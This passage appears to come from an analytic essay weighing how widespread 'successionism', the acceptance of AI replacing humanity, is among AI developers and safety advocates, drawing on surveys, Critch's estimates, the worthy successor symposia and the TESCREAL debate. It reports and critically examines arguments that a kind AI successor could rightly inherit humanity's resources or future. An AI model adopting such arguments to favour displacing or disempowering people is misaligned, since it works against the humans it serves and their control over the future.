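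In a smaller survey in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25%. The organisers did not ask what they would think of a good successor, but some brought it up anyway. One wrote that it would not count as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded a future in which people "deliberately empower a successor species" that keeps many human values.

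These comments are good evidence for Torres's point about definitions. At least one leader in the field did not count a future without present-day humans as a loss of human control, provided it reflected what humans had wanted. But there are only two comments, and neither respondent said such a future would be desirable. One critic of the survey guessed that the people at the event represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

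A better survey would describe a conscious and kind AI successor, specify that nobody dies by violence, and ask whether it would be acceptable for humans to disappear. It would then ask again supposing that humanity consented, and again supposing that the successors were uploaded or enhanced humans instead of AI. The answers would show how many people hold each of the three kinds of opposition, which no published figure does.

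### Guesses about AI developers

The best-known figures are Critch's, which cover people who build AI. In 2024 he guessed that 1% to 10% of developers were comfortable with successionism. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on utilitarians at AI companies, attributes two more specific estimates to him. It reports his estimate that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should accept extinction, as most species eventually must. It also reports his estimate that about 10% are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better for it.

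Depending on how much the two groups overlap, the total is between 10%, which is within his 2024 range, and 15%, which is above it. AI Frontiers doesn't explain how Critch estimated the size of either group. His estimates are best treated as a well-connected researcher's opinion that developers who accept replacement are a minority, though not a tiny one.

AI Frontiers finds the larger group more worrying because its reasoning starts from kindness. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, regardless of who has it, which leads to Carlsmith's problem of AIs that could produce more happiness with humanity's resources than humans could. Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and have discussed a compromise that would give them 99.99% of resources and leave humans 0.01%. The human share would be large if the total were a galaxy, but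 humans would still be at the margin, which is what Torres objects to.

A commentary in AI Frontiers claims that a large fraction of the people involved in AI development hold or lean towards utilitarianism, but gives no count. Its evidence includes personal ties, such as the fact that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lived in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties make it plausible that effective altruist ideas circulate at Anthropic, but they don't show what anyone there thinks about human extinction. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

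Its more careful claim is that a utilitarian might accept a *risk* of extinction to preserve the chance of a vast and happy AI population. That is a reasonable worry, particularly because some of these people work on alignment and so belong to the safety field as well as the industry. But being willing to risk extinction is different from being willing to be replaced, and many developers who have never heard of total utilitarianism take the same risk for money or prestige.

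Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told The Wall Street Journal that many AI researchers complain about people being too committed to the human species. He gave no percentage, but said that "the number of people who hold that belief is small" and that they hold positions of great influence, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In another interview, quoted by Torres, Lanier said he had met many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe people out. The two remarks are compatible, since someone as well connected as Lanier can meet many members of a small minority.

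Because such people are powerful, Torres concludes that pro-extinctionism is "not a fringe ideology, but closer to the mainstream". This confuses a view's influence with how many people hold it. Lanier distinguishes the two, as does Bengio when he warns of a powerful fringe. A few executives who want a successor to humanity may be dangerous, but their views are not evidence of what the average safety researcher thinks.

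Public statements probably understate support for replacement among both AI company employees and safety advocates, though nobody knows by how much. According to AI Frontiers, Michael Druggan expressed successionist opinions on X and shortly afterwards announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". His example could lead other employees to keep quiet. Safety advocates who would welcome a good successor also have reason to keep quiet, because many of their allies would leave if they said so.

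### The worthy successor symposia

Faggella has tried to get people to share views they won't express at work. In June 2025 he gathered guests at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss what should come after humanity. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which draws on a Wired report, quotes him as saying that people at the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it".

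Faggella, who hosted the party, said that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, researchers from all the top Western laboratories, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". As the host, he had an incentive to make the guests sound important, and many philosophers who write about AGI would doubt the last claim.

Vox reporter Sigal Samuel was invited to the next symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition of naming only the keynote speakers. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that influence the American government's AI policy.

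Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. The audience applauded loudly. A couple of dozen people went for drinks afterwards, and they wanted different things. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and some wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist looked forward to merging people with AI and letting the AI direct its own evolution, although he expected only a select group of humans to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

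Carson, the former member of Congress, took the other side, telling the symposium, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" In the remarks that Vox quotes, he offered a way to have the benefits of AI without a worthy successor, but did not argue that such a successor would be impossible or worthless. That is a good argument for people who want cures and cheaper energy, but Faggella's audience had come to discuss whether something might matter more than giving humans what they want, which is all a tool does.

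Faggella joked in reply that there was probably no other room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson. The joke was also an estimate of how common successionism is, from one of its leading promoters, and it is much lower than Torres's. Carson's presence also shows that not everyone who attends a symposium on worthy successors is a successionist.

The symposia show that some people at leading AI companies sincerely accept human extinction, since the researcher on the balcony had nothing obvious to gain by pretending. We can't infer from them what share of those companies' staff agree, because people who hate the idea mostly didn't attend. Vox also doesn't report which of the company employees there, if any, worked on safety.

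### What can a shared label show?

Torres uses the TESCREAL label to generalize from individuals to a movement. In a 2023 essay for Salon, Torres wrote that, according to the TESCREAL ideologies, it doesn't ultimately matter whether our species continues to exist, and some futures in which it disappears forever would be good. If AI safety advocates hold these ideologies, and the ideologies really imply this, no survey is needed to establish the advocates' views.

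Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, rejects the first of those conditions. Brennan accepts that the people Torres groups together share some assumptions when they argue, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what the parties share, but it wouldn't help the peasant guess which one wanted to cut taxes. Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Brennan writes that it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism.

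James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh similarly argued in 2023 that the label lumps together philosophies that contradict one another and overlooks the left-wing tradition of hoping for a better future through technology. Their point matters for replacement because a person can want technology to make everybody healthier and freer without wanting anything to replace humans.

Neither criticism shows that few safety advocates would accept a successor. Brennan's "not uncommon" and Panickssery's "large fraction" are both impressions. Brennan also makes concessions that Torres's opponents might not like. Brennan's list of assumptions includes the claim that "intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars", and Brennan adds that TESCREALists usually want nonhuman minds that "transcend their creators". Creating such minds doesn't require humans to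 disappear, but someone who has read only the warnings about extinction would probably be surprised that so many of these people want them to exist.

Brennan has a better reply to the claim that an ideology's implications reveal its followers' views. Effective altruists and rationalists often talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument to a conclusion that seems monstrous. They stop at different points and can seldom explain why. A utilitarian may agree that an AI's happiness counts as much as a person's, and still refuse to conclude that people should make way for AI. Brennan cites research by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own philosophy outside the classroom. AI Frontiers and Torres both infer what people would do from the moral theory they hold, so this is a problem for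 both. But Brennan also says that effective altruists and rationalists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, so critics have more reason to take their thought experiments seriously than a professor's.

Torres and Gebru defend the grouping by pointing to shared founders, funders and ideas. They are right about the founders. Bostrom is a leading transhumanist whose thinking also helped found effective altruism, and Yudkowsky started the rationalist movement. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings make it likely that the idea of a good successor was respectable in these circles from the beginning, but they don't show that it is still respectable among people who joined after reading about chatbots.

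Funding is an even weaker guide to views on replacement. Musk's early gift to FLI and his forecasts about digital intelligence would not have led people to expect FLI's 2026 declaration.

Shared ideas are more relevant, and one example concerns replacement directly. Researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If humans died out and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly for intelligent life that began on Earth. According to AI Frontiers, the purpose of the distinction was to play down the harm of human extinction. The distinction shows that some researchers at an influential institute did not treat replacement by happy AIs as the loss of everything that mattered. But anyone who cared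 especially about humans would also want a separate word for the threat to them, so the term alone doesn't show how its users ranked the two risks.

Other observers have grouped these people differently. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander originally put effective altruists on Musk's side of the quarrel with Page, and effective accelerationists on Page's. Effective accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible, and their founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The Wall Street Journal's essayist, David Price, described the "cheerful apocalyptics" as a third camp, separate from the optimists and from the "doomers" who want a pause. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints part of his interview with Sutton. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he saw nothing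 "sacred about human DNA".

Price sorts people into three camps by what they want done about AI now, which puts Sutton and Yudkowsky far apart. Sorting people by whether they could accept a good enough successor to humanity would put those two closer together, and would put Kulveit and Soares further apart than their shared fear of AI suggests.
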